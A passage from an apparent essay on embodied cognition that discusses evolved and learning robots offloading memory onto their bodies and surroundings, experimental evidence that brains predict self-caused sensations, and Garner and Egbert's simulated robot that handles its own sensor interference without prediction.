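Without the second rule, a heading error of 3 degrees would be enough to make the robot turn the wrong way. It would drift about 21 centimetres over 4 metres and end up 31 centimetres from the left wall and 29 from the right. With the second rule, the corridor has two attractors, one beside each wall, with a tipping point in the middle, so it can preserve the effect of a past input as the self-exciting neuron did.

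The cue is absent at the junction, but the robot can still sense information about it. The robot has to produce this signal itself, by moving over to the wall while it can still see the cue, whereas the robots that Clark and Toribio criticised found a usable signal already present in their surroundings.

### Two cues and four destinations

The simple T-maze has such an easy reactive solution that there is no selection pressure to evolve another. Carvalho and Nolfi therefore used a double T-maze, in which the robot passes two green cues in the first corridor and then reaches two junctions. The cues show, in order, which way to turn at each junction, so there are four possible destinations.

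Carvalho and Nolfi simulated a round robot 17 centimetres across, with infrared sensors, a rotating scanner and a camera. They varied its starting position and direction and the size of the maze from trial to trial. They evolved three kinds of controller, ten times each. The reactive one connected sensors directly to motors. The second added six internal neurons whose activity depended partly on their own previous activity. The third also connected those neurons to one another. They tested the best robot of each kind on 600 trials. In a separate test, they moved robots mid-trial to a position and orientation that normally led to a different destination.

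| Controller | Trials that ended at the right destination | Result when moved in mid-trial |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 71.7% | Followed the new position in 98% of cases |
| Internal neurons | 92.8% | Followed the new position in 98% of cases |
| Interconnected internal neurons | 96.3% | Returned to the original route in 60% of cases |

A robot that always went to the same destination would be right in a quarter of trials, so 71.7 per cent is a high score for a controller with no internal state. The cues led the reactive robot to take up different positions and orientations in the first corridor, and its position there determined its position in the second. After two cues on the right, it ended up far to the right, turned right at the first junction, came out on the right side of the second corridor, and turned right again. After a right cue and then a left cue, it ended up near the middle.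 It still turned right at the first junction, but came out on the left side of the second corridor and turned left.

The reactive robot did poorly on one of the four patterns. When the cues were left and then right, it went to the left-left destination in 46.7 per cent of trials and to the right-left destination in 10.7 per cent, so it failed more often than it succeeded. If the four patterns were equally common, this one would account for about half of its errors.

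The robots with internal neurons did better, but they were still offloading. They used their internal state to line up more consistently before reaching the cues, to filter out noise, and to keep the routes to different destinations further apart. The figures in the table slightly overstate their performance because they come from the best robot of each kind. Across all ten evolutionary runs, the three kinds of controller did not differ significantly in performance, and only a minority of runs produced a robot that came close to solving the task.

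### Moving the robot during the delay

Carvalho and Nolfi could predict the reactive robot's destination with 84 per cent accuracy from its position and orientation 40 centimetres before the first junction. That shows only that an observer can decode the destination from this information. Moving the robot tests whether its position affects where it goes. Biologists run a similar test on homing ants by picking them up and putting them down somewhere else.

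The reactive robot had to follow its new position because it had no other information about the cues. The second robot's result is more informative, because its neurons could have kept a trace of the cues. When its position and its past pointed to different choices, it followed its position 98 per cent of the time. So a robot with internal state can do well on a memory task without using that state to remember the cue.

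The third robot did use internal state. When Carvalho and Nolfi moved it off its route, it returned in 60 per cent of cases, which they attribute to internal neurons that kept information about earlier input. If they held it still for one second after moving it, it recovered in only 20 per cent of cases, and after three seconds it never recovered. The robot kept the same information in two places, and the internal copy acted as a short-lived backup.

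Carvalho and Nolfi then evolved robots that received random knocks in half of their trials. The best of these could recover in most cases even after three seconds. Its ability to reach the right destination undisturbed evolved before its ability to recover from being moved. Knocks in every trial gave worse results. At each 50-millisecond update, those robots had a 15 per cent chance of being shifted 3 to 9 centimetres to one side and turned by up to 15 degrees, or about three knocks a second. Reactive robots did very badly, as one would expect, but robots with internal neurons also did much worse than before, even in tests without knocks.

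Carvalho and Nolfi think this happens because acting early is useful in itself. A driver who has to turn left at the end of the street benefits from moving into the left-hand lane straight away. Similarly, a robot that begins its turn as soon as it sees the cue doesn't need to store a decision until it reaches the junction. If it waits, it must carry out the stored decision there without hitting the walls, even though its sensors don't tell it exactly where in the junction it is.

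They go further and say we can't assume there is a solution that relies on internal states alone. That seems too cautious, because a programmer could easily store two turns in a robot, keep it in the middle of each corridor, and have it make the turns in order. Their experiments show that evolution did not find such a solution with these small networks.

### Too little room, no walls, too many cues

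Carvalho and Nolfi also tried to prevent offloading by narrowing the corridors to 29 centimetres, which left a centred robot only 6 centimetres on either side. Most of the robots that evolved there could reach only one of the four destinations. In two runs, a robot with interconnected neurons reached three, about as well as the reactive robot had done in the wide maze. The size-comparing agent had kept the first size in its neurons when it could not move, but most of the robots in the narrow corridors failed at their task.

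The experiments did not include a corridor without walls. The argument that offloading would fail there is that an early event can affect a late action only if the difference it makes lasts and the robot can sense it. A robot crossing open ground has nothing to correct its drift, so the difference the cue made may not last. Even if it does, the robot has no nearby surface from which to sense it. One could test this by removing the walls between the cues and the first junction. A robot might still succeed by using some other lasting feature, such as a distant light or the direction it was facing.

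These robots had to remember at most two cues. Each further cue doubles the number of positions that the robot must keep apart. In the imaginary 60-centimetre corridor, two positions can be 40 centimetres apart, but four evenly spaced ones are about 13 centimetres apart and eight are less than 6. The middle positions are also harder to hold, because the robot can't simply stay close to a wall. The real robots also used differences in orientation, which gave them some extra room, but the best reactive robot still confused two of its four routes. Performance seems very likely to fall further with a third cue, though Carvalho and Nolfi did not try one. A network can store another cue by adding a neuron that switches on and stays on, but a reactive robot must fit the extra positions into the same corridor.

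Whether an agent can offload memory also depends on its body. *Sooner than Expected* (2016) describes a task meant to need one bit of internal memory, in which an agent must go up a gradient to its highest level and then down to its lowest. Halfway along, the level is the same in both directions, so the agent apparently has to remember which way it is going. An agent that slides along a line and has no front or back does have to remember this, but a robot that always drives forwards and turns round at each end would store that bit in the direction it faces.

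### A robot mouse that learns from a delayed reward

The robots in the double T-maze did not learn during their lives, because evolution had fixed their connections. Bovet and Pfeifer (2005), in *Emergence of delayed reward learning from sensorimotor coordination*, described a robot that did learn. It had whiskers on both sides, a camera with an all-round view, infrared sensors and a reward sensor. Its network connected every sense and the steering to one another, and the connections changed when two of these were active at the same time. It had no dedicated store for past events. *Robots with Self-Developing Brains* (Bovet, 2007) gives a fuller account of this robot's T-maze experiment.

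The robot received a reward or a punishment at the end of each arm. A transparent cylinder at the junction touched its whiskers on the side where the reward lay. Bovet moved the cylinder and the reward to the other side after every third trial. In the longest run, of 48 trials, the robot turned the wrong way only four times, each time just after the reward had moved in the same direction. It made no mistakes after trial 22, although the reward changed sides eight more times. By then it must have been using the cylinder as a cue, because a robot that returned to the last rewarded side would have turned the wrong way after every change.

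Delayed rewards normally seem to require memory, because the learner has to connect the reward with a turn it made earlier. Bovet's robot did not keep a record of the turn. One side of the surroundings looked different from the rest, in one maze because of a coloured wall, and this set off the learning in three steps:

1. On the first trial, the robot turns by chance, say to the left, and finds the reward. The coloured wall is now on its right, and the network links the reward with that view.
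2. On the next trial, activity in the reward part of the network spreads along this link and produces a *desired* view, with the wall on the right. The robot actually sees the wall straight ahead, and the difference makes it turn left.
3. Because the reward usually stays where it was, the robot now tends to turn towards the side where its whiskers touch the cylinder. The network gradually links touch on one side with turning to that side, and this link takes over.

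The robot could not learn the task without its camera, even though the view gave no information about where the reward was. In simulation, a temperature difference between the two arms worked in place of vision. The simulated robot also learned the task when the cue was on the side opposite the reward. Its success depended on the reward staying on the same side fairly often, because learning starts from the habit of going back to the same side.

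The experiment provides little evidence about remembering a cue over a delay, because the robot feels the cylinder at the moment it has to turn, which Bovet lists as one of the conditions for success. The robot does cope with a later delay, between the turn and the reward, and Bovet has a good case that it does so without any record of what it just did.

Bovet's broader claim, that nothing inside the robot represents its past, is harder to accept. The connection weights change from trial to trial and guide the next turn, so they are a form of memory. Bovet grants that they partly represent the robot's history, but he argues that any memory must also include the surroundings, because the robot can't learn the task without the coloured wall. Yet he also reports that once the robot has learned the task, it still turns correctly without the wall, so the weights must store what it has learned.

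Facchin argued that the weights in the sonar network were not representations, partly because they stayed fixed while the network ran. That reason doesn't apply to weights that change whenever the robot finds a reward. Even so, the final link between whiskers and steering may be just a learned reflex, since the cue is present when the link acts. The desired view in the second step is a better candidate for an internal representation. It is a pattern in the network that corresponds to a view the robot does not currently have, and it steers the robot in place of that view. The same units could hold many other views, so the pattern also nearly meets Haugeland's requirement of a general scheme.

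## Evidence that brains predict the sensations they cause

Bovet's robot mouse steered by the difference between its current view and a view that its network produced from past experience. Many neuroscientists think that whenever an animal moves, its brain makes a similar comparison between the sensations it predicted the movement would cause and the sensations that arrive.

Such predictions could be useful because sense organs respond the same way whatever stimulates them. In an example from the biologist Erich von Holst, someone who shakes a branch can get the same signals from their skin and joints as someone whose hand rests on a branch shaken by the wind. In 1950, von Holst and his colleague Horst Mittelstaedt named self-caused input reafference and externally caused input exafference.

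Telling self-caused sensations from externally caused ones looks like a representation-hungry problem. Identical inputs call for different responses depending on their cause, which is dilation in Clark and Toribio's sense. No separate signal indicates the cause, just as none indicates that a ring belongs to the Pope.

### A copy of the command

Von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed that when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy, called the efference copy, to the parts that process sensation. Later researchers added a forward model, a learned mechanism that uses the copy to predict the resulting sensation. On the predict-and-subtract account, the brain subtracts this prediction from the sensory input and treats the rest as externally caused. If the skin signals 10 units of pressure and the brain predicted 7, it attributes the other 3 to an outside cause.

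Their evidence came partly from flies. A fly inside a rotating striped drum turns with the stripes, a reflex that helps it stay on course when the wind pushes it. When the fly turns on its own in a stationary drum, the stripes sweep across its eyes in much the same way, but the reflex doesn't pull it back. *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2023) recounts how the experimenters rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees, which swapped its eyes and reversed the apparent motion of the stripes. When this fly began to turn, it overcompensated and started to spin.

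| Account | Normal fly starts to turn | Fly with reversed head starts to turn |
|---|---|---|
| The reflex is always on, with no efference copy | Reflex opposes the turn | Reflex strengthens the turn |
| The reflex switches off during the fly's own movements | Turns freely | Turns freely |
| The fly subtracts the motion it expects | Turns freely | Reflex strengthens the turn |
| What the fly did | Turned freely | Spun |

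Only subtracting the expected motion from the seen motion fits both results. If the fly turns right at 10 degrees per second, the stripes move left at the same speed. The fly expects this, so nothing remains for the reflex to correct. With the head reversed, the eyes signal motion to the right at 10 degrees per second. Subtracting the expected 10 to the left leaves 20 to the right, so the reflex turns the fly further right.

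People can get a similar effect by pressing gently on one eye, which makes the world seem to move. The world seems still when the eye muscles move the eye. Wilkins and Stathis point out that the person causes the movement in both cases. Apparently the brain compensates for commands to the eye muscles but not for commands to the finger.

### The negative image in an electric fish

In these cases researchers infer the prediction from behaviour, but they have recorded it in mormyrids, a family of African fish that emit weak electric pulses. Some receptors in a mormyrid's skin detect the faint electric fields of other animals, but the fish's own pulses also stimulate them.

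In 1981 the neuroscientist Curtis Bell reported recordings from cells in the brain region that first receives these signals. He gave the fish a drug that paralysed it and silenced its electric organ. Its brain kept issuing the command to discharge, but no pulse followed, so Bell could supply a stimulus after each command instead. Over several minutes, the cells' response to the stimulus shrank. When he switched the stimulus off, the command alone produced the opposite response. For example, it inhibited cells that the stimulus had excited. This "negative image" gradually faded as the brain issued more commands with no stimulus after them.

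Later work showed how the fish can learn it. The cells receive many inputs that carry the command copy, and these become active at different delays after the command. In simplified form, a cell's response is

r(t) = s(t) + Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ(t)

where t is the time since the command, s(t) is the sensory input, gᵢ(t) is the activity of command input i, and wᵢ is the strength of its connection. After each command the connections change by

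Δwᵢ = −η Σₜ r(t) gᵢ(t)

where η is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning. If the cell is too active at some moment, the inputs that were active at that moment lose strength, and if it is too quiet they gain strength. Learning stops when the weighted sum of the command inputs cancels s(t). Suppose the fish's own pulse adds 10 units of activity at a certain delay and each discharge removes a fifth of what is left. After ten discharges, only about 1 unit remains. The pulses of other fish arrive at random times relative to the command, so the circuit doesn't learn to cancel them.

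The negative image passes the three tests applied to Fitzpatrick's agent. An experimenter can decode the expected input from it, it changes how the cells respond, and it continues to act when the stimulus is missing. The circuit can also form a different image for each of many stimuli, which brings it much closer to Haugeland's general scheme than the Markov brain's single latch did.

The fish's negative image is one of the better candidates for an internal representation in a real animal, even though it represents only the next fraction of a second of electrical noise. The fish forms this image from past input and revises it when it turns out to be wrong. An anti-representationalist could compare the image to the counterweight of a lift, which cancels the weight of the car without representing it, but a counterweight is chosen by an engineer, not by the lift itself.

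### Pressing on one's own finger

The best-known human evidence comes from a force-matching task that Shergill, Bays and colleagues introduced in *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003). They first ran a tit-for-tat experiment on six pairs of people. A motor pressed one person's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, and the two people then took turns pressing each other's finger as hard as their own had just been pressed. Neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose by an average of 38 per cent on each turn and had grown by 3.2 newtons after eight turns.

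To find out why, Shergill and colleagues tested 12 more people one at a time. A motor pressed on each person's left index finger with a force between 0.5 and 2.75 newtons, and the person then reproduced that force on the same finger. When they pressed with their right index finger, they consistently pressed too hard. They were much more accurate when they used a joystick that controlled the motor. On a graph of produced against original force, the line for direct pressing started 0.53 newtons higher than the joystick line and was 49 per cent steeper. Someone who matched forces exactly with the joystick would therefore press with about 3.5 newtons when reproducing a force of 2 newtons directly.

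The usual explanation is that the brain predicts the touch from the command to press and weakens the sensation, so people press harder to make up for it. Moving a joystick has an unfamiliar relation to the force on the finger, so the brain doesn't predict the touch.

Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025), in *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, fitted a model to four sets of force-matching data. People might get a force wrong because they misremember it, so they compared direct presses with joystick or slider matches of the same force, since errors of memory should affect both equally. In one data set, from 121 people, direct presses were on average 1.61 times as strong as those matches. A self-produced force therefore felt about 38 per cent weaker (1 − 1/1.61). Direct presses also varied more from trial to trial, which Valè and colleagues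 had expected because a noisy prediction should add errors to the sensation.

Dividing the force by a factor fitted the data much better than subtracting a fixed amount. This is still consistent with predict-and-subtract, which removes more when the brain expects more. Subtracting 38 per cent of an accurately predicted force has the same average effect as dividing by 1.61, so any such subtraction is far from complete.

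A brain could weaken self-caused touches in proportion to their force if it knew only that they were coming, just as turning down a radio weakens every sound in proportion without predicting any of them. So Valè and colleagues' view that division requires a fine prediction of the force seems doubtful. Better evidence for a detailed prediction comes from experiments that change when and where the touch arrives.

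### Delayed touch and tickling

Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (1998), in *Central cancellation of self-produced tickle sensation*, scanned people's brains while a device, moved either by their own right hand or by the experimenter, stroked their left palm. People found their own strokes less ticklish. In *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli*, Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999) had people move one robot with their left hand while a second robot copied the movement on their right palm. This let the experimenters delay the stroke or change its direction while the person still caused it. Medical Xpress' *Why we can't tickle ourselves* (2016) gives the delays as 100 to 300 milliseconds. The touch felt more ticklish as the delay grew and as its path departed further from the hand's movement.

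A later experiment showed that people can learn to predict a touch that follows their movement after a new delay. Kilteni, Houborg and Ehrsson (2019), in *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, had 30 people tap a sensor with the right index finger, which made a motor tap the left one. After 500 taps with no added delay, an immediate tap of 2 newtons felt about 0.14 newtons weaker than it did when the right hand was at rest, and a tap delayed by 100 milliseconds didn't feel weaker. After 500 taps with a 100-millisecond delay, the immediate tap felt stronger than before and the delayed one felt weaker. People who showed a larger change for the immediate tap tended to show a larger change for the delayed one, as expected if a single prediction had moved to a later time.

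These effects are small. The data were inconclusive on whether the delayed tap, even after training, felt weaker than a tap with the hand at rest. In a tickling version with 30 other people, training with a 150-millisecond delay reduced how often they chose the delayed touch as more ticklish from an average of 73 per cent to 65 per cent, which was barely statistically significant. Still, if the brain merely dulled touch during movement, training would not be expected to change the timing of that dulling.

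### Suppression, enhancement and lost confidence

Many animals simply dull their senses while they act. A cricket chirps by rubbing its wings together and hears with ears on its front legs. One of its nerve cells fires almost in step with the commands to the wing muscles and inhibits the hearing pathway throughout each burst. This signal depends on a copy of the command, but it only has to arrive on time and doesn't need to predict how the chirp will sound.

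People also feel touch less well on a limb that is moving. Some researchers have suggested that in the force-matching task this suppression spreads from the pressing finger to the resting one, and that it is weaker with a joystick because the hand exerts less force. Valè and colleagues tested the idea on data from 16 people whose presses reached the resting finger at half, equal or double strength. To produce the same force on that finger, people had to press four times as hard in the half-strength condition as in the double-strength one. If suppression grew with the effort of pressing, it should have differed greatly between conditions, but the estimated suppression factors were 1.18, 1.20 and 1.19.

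A suppression that was either on or off would also pass that test. It does not explain as easily a 2006 experiment by Paul Bays and colleagues, in which the touch felt weaker when people expected their fingers to meet, even if they didn't meet, but not when people made the same movement without expecting contact. *Motor imagery involves predicting the sensory consequences of the imagined movement* extends the claim to movements that people only imagine. *An improvement in perception of self-generated tactile stimuli following theta-burst stimulation* reports that magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex made 16 people perceive their own presses more accurately, as measured by force matching before and after.

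In 2022 Emily Thomas and colleagues reported the opposite effect, that action makes a predicted touch feel stronger. They attributed the usual weakening to the touch that the active finger receives when the two fingers meet. It is plausible that prediction strengthens a sensation, since in much of perception people detect what they expect more easily. Job and Kilteni (2023) replied with three experiments. They added a condition in which people did not move and had nothing to predict the touch from, and self-caused touch felt weaker than touch in that condition. They concluded that the earlier enhancement came from the condition used for comparison. Their reply looks convincing for touch between the hands. Both groups believed that the brain predicts the touch, but they disagreed about how the prediction changes the sensation.

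In their 2013 paper *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, Harriet Brown and colleagues propose instead that the brain becomes less confident in its estimate of a force it causes itself. Their simulation reproduces the force-matching results on the assumption that people report the lower end of the range of forces they consider likely. Valè and colleagues object that nothing else in perception research suggests that uncertainty about a force should make it feel weaker.

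### Networks and robots that learn the difference

Experiments with artificial systems show what is needed to learn this distinction. In *Emergence of sensory attenuation based upon the free-energy principle*, Idei, Ohata and colleagues (2022) trained a recurrent network to predict a simulated robot's joint angles and the position of a red object. The object moved with the robot's hand in half of the training sequences and independently in the other half. The network had sensory layers, a layer that combined them, and a top layer that could distinguish the two situations.

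Early in training, the sensory layers responded increasingly strongly in both situations, but their response to self-caused movement then gradually declined. In tests of ten trained networks, the sensory layers changed their state significantly less when the object moved with the hand, because the combining layer could account for both movements at once. The researchers did not build in this weakening, though they did train the networks to predict. With one setting changed, the network predicted its training data more accurately but did not develop the normal weakening. So a system can predict self-caused input well without damping its response to it.

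A network trained only to predict sensations has no obvious way to distinguish the ones it causes from the ones it doesn't, because many external events are also predictable. For example, someone who sees a door being pushed shut can predict the sound it will make. Wilkins and Stathis give the example of a two-legged robot that learned to predict the effects of its movements on flat ground. Its predictions included the pull of gravity, which its movements do not cause, so they would have been wrong on Mars.

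Their solution is to compare acting with doing nothing. A network f predicts how an observation x will change after action a, and the self-caused part is

f(x, a) − f(x, ∅)

where ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose a cart balances a pole, and a push would change the pole's rotation speed by 0.30 units while doing nothing would change it by 0.05. The push caused 0.25 and gravity caused the rest. The method separated the two on a cart of this kind. It also distinguished a chicken from the passing cars in a video game, and in a simulated scene it separated an agent's own turns from those of a rotating platform under its feet. It requires that the agent has sometimes done nothing, and that outside influences would have been the same whichever action it took.

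This comparison meets the absence criterion exactly, because when the agent pushes the cart, the state in which it did nothing never happens, and f(x, ∅) stands in for that state. But the agents in these experiments did not use the result to choose their actions, so the network's estimate passes the decoding test but not the use test.

A robot can get surprisingly far with much less. Stoytchev (2011), in *Self-detection in robots*, put six coloured markers on a robot arm and let it watch itself through a camera while it made 500 random movements over about 45 minutes. The robot measured the time between each command and the next visible movement, and found a typical delay of about 1.03 seconds. It then classified a marker as part of itself if two proportions were both above three quarters:

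- how often the marker moved at about the right delay after a command that could move it
- how many of the marker's movements came at about the right delay after a command.

"About the right delay" meant within 25 per cent, or roughly 0.78 to 1.29 seconds. When the video also showed a second arm moving independently, the robot sorted all 12 markers correctly. Both proportions were above 0.9 for its own markers and below 0.23 for the others.

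The method failed in one case, when the second arm copied every movement two thirds of a second later while the robot was still learning its own delay. The robot learned a delay of 1.36 seconds, between its own and the copy's. Given the correct delay in advance, it told the two arms apart easily. Stoytchev's robot predicts only that some part of its body will start to move in about a second, not what it will see. Knowing this delay was enough for it to distinguish its body from other things.

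*From Prediction to Self* (Ye, June 2026) tested whether a network that uses its own actions to predict also carries a readable record of them. The 192-unit network predicted a four-channel signal, and its actions altered one of the channels. A simple readout of the network's state detected only 12.3 per cent of the moments when it had acted within the last 50 steps, even after training that pushed the network to mark them. Adding an input that carried a fading trace of recent actions raised this to 56.5 per cent. Yet in a related set-up, access to the current action reduced prediction error by about 81 per cent with or without the trace.

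Most of these figures come from a single training run, and the gap concerns only whether the network had acted recently. In another of Ye's experiments, a network trained to mark whether it was acting *now* did so about 95 per cent of the time. Once an action has stopped altering the signal, a record of it may not help prediction, so it isn't surprising that the network lacks one. The result is still a reason for caution about decoding. Fitzpatrick found neurons whose activity carried information about width but made little difference to behaviour, and here a system benefits from information about its action without keeping a record that an observer can easily read.

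### Using a prediction and needing one

The force-matching task is good evidence that people predict self-caused touch, but they could do the task without predicting. Valè and colleagues note that a person could use a simple feedback loop, pressing harder until the finger feels as it did before. Prediction makes people worse at the task. In one of the data sets, people with schizophrenia weakened the feel of their own touch less than healthy volunteers did (by a factor of 1.37, compared with 1.71), so they matched the forces more accurately.

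In 2018 Armen Enikolopov, Larry Abbott and Nathaniel Sawtell reported that disturbing the learning behind the negative image made electric fish worse at detecting prey-like signals. This shows that this fish, with its particular receptors, relies on its predictions, but not that every animal needs such predictions.

Brown and colleagues argue that animals can't act without weakening the sensory input they cause themselves. On their theory, a movement starts when the brain predicts that a limb is already moving, and the muscles then make the prediction true. Sensory signals indicate that the limb is still, so the movement can't begin unless the brain gives those signals less weight. But the argument applies only to agents that start their movements by predicting them, and Brooks's robots got around a laboratory without doing so.

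Coping with self-caused input requires prediction only if no other way of coping works. An agent might instead keep still while it senses, or move so that its own interference does no harm. A single agent that succeeded like this would refute the general claim, and in one simulation an evolved light-seeking robot does cope with its own interference without predicting it.

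## A light-seeking robot that copes with its own interference without predicting it

*Embodiment enables non-predictive ways of coping with self-caused sensory stimuli* (Garner and Egbert, 2022) describes a simulated robot with two wheels and two light sensors. Its task is to get close to a lamp and stay there, but its motors also stimulate its light sensors. Motors can disturb sensors in real robots too, and the obvious remedy is to predict the disturbance and cancel it. Garner and Egbert set up a task that this remedy would in principle solve perfectly, then examined the solutions that simulated evolution produced.

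### The robot and its interference

The robot is a disc with a wheel on each side, on an endless flat plane. Each wheel's motor has an activity m between −1 (full reverse) and 1 (full forward), and the robot turns when the two activities differ. The sensors sit on the rim, one pointing 60 degrees to the left of straight ahead and the other 60 degrees to the right. A sensor's reading, s, rises as the robot gets closer to the lamp and as the sensor turns to face it. The reading is zero when the lamp is 90 degrees or more from the direction the sensor points. Together the sensors cover everything except a wedge of about 60 degrees directly behind the robot.

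The controller is a CTRNN with ten neurons. Two sensor neurons feed six interneurons, which connect to one another and to two motor neurons. The motor neurons also connect back to the interneurons, so the network has something like an efference copy available. Each sensor neuron receives a mixture of light and interference:

s′ = (1 − λ) s + λ ψ(m)

Here m is the activity of the motor on the same side, the function ψ converts it into interference between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much of the input is interference. In the three main experiments λ is 0.5. An input of 0.4 could then come from a light reading of 0.8 with no interference, or from interference of 0.8 in complete darkness.

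A network that could predict the interference could remove it exactly. With λ at 0.5, rearranging the equation gives s = 2s′ − ψ(m). If the input is 0.7 and the network computes from its own motor activity that ψ(m) is 0.8, the light reading must be 0.6. A CTRNN with enough neurons can approximate any smooth function, so in principle it could learn ψ.

The wiring makes this harder than it looks from the formula. No other neuron can act on a sensor neuron, so any subtraction has to happen after the sensor neuron has applied the S-shaped function σ to its input. If the neuron has no bias and its state starts at 0, light that adds 1 unit to the state raises the output by 0.23. If interference has already added 3 units, the same light raises the output by only 0.03. The interneurons would therefore have to subtract the interference and also amplify the remainder by the right amount. The simulation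 has no noise, so the information is still there, but six interneurons may not recover it easily.

Garner and Egbert used three kinds of interference, one in each experiment. The table shows how strong each is when a motor runs at different levels in either direction.

| Interference | Motor at 0.2 | Motor at 0.4 | Motor at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Unavoidable | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
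| Time-dependent | Swings slowly between 0 and 1 | Swings faster | Swings faster still |

A genetic algorithm tuned the network in populations of 50. In each generation, every robot faced four lamp positions, all 3 units from its starting point. Its score depended on its squared distance from the lamp at each moment, multiplied by the time elapsed, so its position late in the trial mattered most, but reaching the lamp quickly also helped. The score did not reward the robot for distinguishing light from interference.

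### Reversing towards the lamp

Garner and Egbert first evolved a population with no interference and used it as the starting point for the other three experiments. The best robot in this population approaches the lamp backwards. It reverses past with the lamp on its right until the lamp comes into the right sensor's view at close range. The sharp rise in the reading makes the robot drive forwards, turning gently left, until the lamp is behind it and out of view. Then it reverses again. It doesn't retrace its path, because it turns by different amounts when driving forwards and in reverse.

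Garner and Egbert sum up the strategy in two rules: drive backwards if you can't see the light, and drive forwards if you can. The first rule works because the blind wedge is behind the robot, so a lamp that neither sensor detects must be there. The robot therefore needs no record of where it last detected the lamp.

The cycle of reversing and advancing is an attractor in the same sense as the walking rhythms. It keeps the robot near the lamp for far longer than the 10 time units that each trial lasted during evolution. The left sensor often contributes nothing. When the lamp starts on the robot's right, disabling the left sensor doesn't change the robot's path at all.

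### Staying below the threshold

The first kind of interference acts almost like a switch:

ψ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−50(|m| − 0.5)))

A motor running at less than half power in either direction produces almost no interference, and one running above half power produces nearly the full amount. The robot can therefore avoid interference by going slowly, but this lowers its score, which rewards reaching the lamp quickly. A controller that kept the original speed and subtracted the interference should do better, as Garner and Egbert point out.

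They evolved five populations and analysed the fittest robot, which had slowed its left motor. In the original robot, that motor's activity ranged from −0.96 to 0.10, with a median of −0.82. In the new robot, it stayed between −0.42 and −0.32, with a median of −0.38. Under the formula, the old median would have produced full interference, while the new robot's motor never produces more than about 0.02.

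The right motor behaved in two ways, depending on where the lamp was. From seven of the 12 lamp positions that Garner and Egbert tested, the robot ended up moving back and forth near the lamp like its ancestor, with both motors at or below the threshold almost all the time. From the other five, it circled the lamp anticlockwise, always driving forwards, with its right motor running at around 0.84. This swamped the right sensor with interference, but the left sensor was the one facing the lamp, and it stayed free of interference. Garner and Egbert call this keeping "one eye on the prize". The strategy depends on each motor interfering only with the sensor on its own side.

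### Interference that arrives with the light

The second kind of interference is ψ(m) = m². Any movement now produces interference, so the robot can reduce it but can't avoid it without stopping. Garner and Egbert doubled the trial length to 20 time units to allow for slower movement.

The best robot again restricted its left motor to a narrow range, but its right motor still varied widely. As in the original strategy, the robot reversed past the lamp until the light suddenly hit its right sensor. The right motor then surged, driving the robot forwards and stimulating the same sensor. A motor at 0.2 adds only 0.02 to the sensor neuron's input, while a motor at 0.9 adds about 0.4. The large interference came when the lamp was already in view, so it strengthened the light's signal rather than obscuring it.

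A loop in which stimulation drives a motor and the motor adds stimulation could sustain itself after the light has gone. Two things prevent that in this robot. Driving forwards moves the right sensor away from the lamp, which removes the light. The network's activity also subsides by itself. When Garner and Egbert gave the right sensor a constant artificial light, the motor's activity surged and then quickly fell.

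They also found that the robot had come to depend on its interference. Without interference in the left sensor, the motors' response to light on the right was weaker and shorter. When they removed interference and tested the robot from 12 lamp positions, its approach succeeded in only two, where its path happened to bring it near the lamp, and it settled into orbit in just one of those. (Their text says they removed interference from the left sensor only, but the caption to the same result says they removed all of it.)

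### Slow light, fast interference

With both of these functions, a motor that runs at a constant level produces constant interference. A network can allow for a constant by making its sensor neurons harder to activate, which takes no prediction, although Garner and Egbert limited the neurons' biases so that this could not fully offset the strongest interference. They designed the third function so that interference would keep changing even if the motor did not:

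ψ = (1 + sin c) / 2

The phase c advances continuously, and faster when the motor works harder. The interference therefore depends on all of the motor's past activity, not just its current activity.

In the evolved robot, the sensor neurons' biases, which act as thresholds here, rose from −0.75 and 0.99 to 4.67 and 3.73. To see how this helps, suppose a neuron's output is at its maximum whenever its input is above 6, the interference swings between 0 and 10, and the lamp adds 7. In the dark, the output flickers because it drops every time the interference falls below 6. With the lamp in view, the input swings between 7 and 17, so the output stays at its maximum, and this steady output indicates light.

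This works because the interference changes much faster than the light does, up to ten times as fast, so every dark period contains several dips in the interference. The robot's behaviour widens the difference. Its motors generally run harder than the original robot's, which speeds up the interference, but it passes the lamp more slowly, so the light lasts longer each time. However, a flash short enough to coincide with a peak in the interference has no effect on this robot, though the other robots respond to flashes that short.

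Here too the interference became part of how the robot works. Light on the left sensor normally excites both motors, but it inhibits them when that sensor's interference is removed.

### Is the task representation-hungry?

Garner and Egbert expect the objection that their task is not representation-hungry enough to require prediction. They agree, and regard this as one of their main results. Coping with self-caused input looked like a representation-hungry problem, but the robots show that it need not be one.

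Their argument separates prediction from the problem it is supposed to solve. Prediction meets the absence criterion because it concerns states of affairs that don't exist yet. The problem is how to respond differently to light and interference, which may produce identical inputs, and it meets only the unruly-inputs criterion. It would also involve absence if prediction were the only solution, but the robots solved it in other ways. An agent that controls its own movements can also prevent the inputs from being identical, because it affects how much interference there is, when it comes, and how the light reaches its sensors.

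Garner and Egbert accept that telling apart truly identical inputs may well be representation-hungry. They think force-matching experiments come close to creating that situation on purpose, because a person can do little except press a finger or move a lever. Outside the laboratory, people have many more ways to affect what they feel. Garner and Egbert cite the size-comparing agent that offloaded its memory as another case where freedom to move made an internal record unnecessary.

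Separating the problem from its solution seems right, and it exposes a gap in the reasoning behind many predictive accounts. A scientist who assumes that the brain must predict will naturally describe the problem as one about future states, so it appears to meet the absence criterion before anyone has looked for alternatives. The parity example showed that whether a problem is unruly depends on the agent's senses, and the robots suggest that it also depends on what the agent can do.

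But the criterion becomes circular if a problem stops being representation-hungry whenever someone solves it without representations. No counterexample to Clark and Toribio would then be possible, and the term would have no predictive value. It is better to apply the criterion to the task as the designer sets it. By that standard, the robot's task was at least mildly unruly, because an input of 0.4 could mean a lamp or darkness. The robots are therefore a modest counterexample to the expectation that unruly inputs call for an internal representation.

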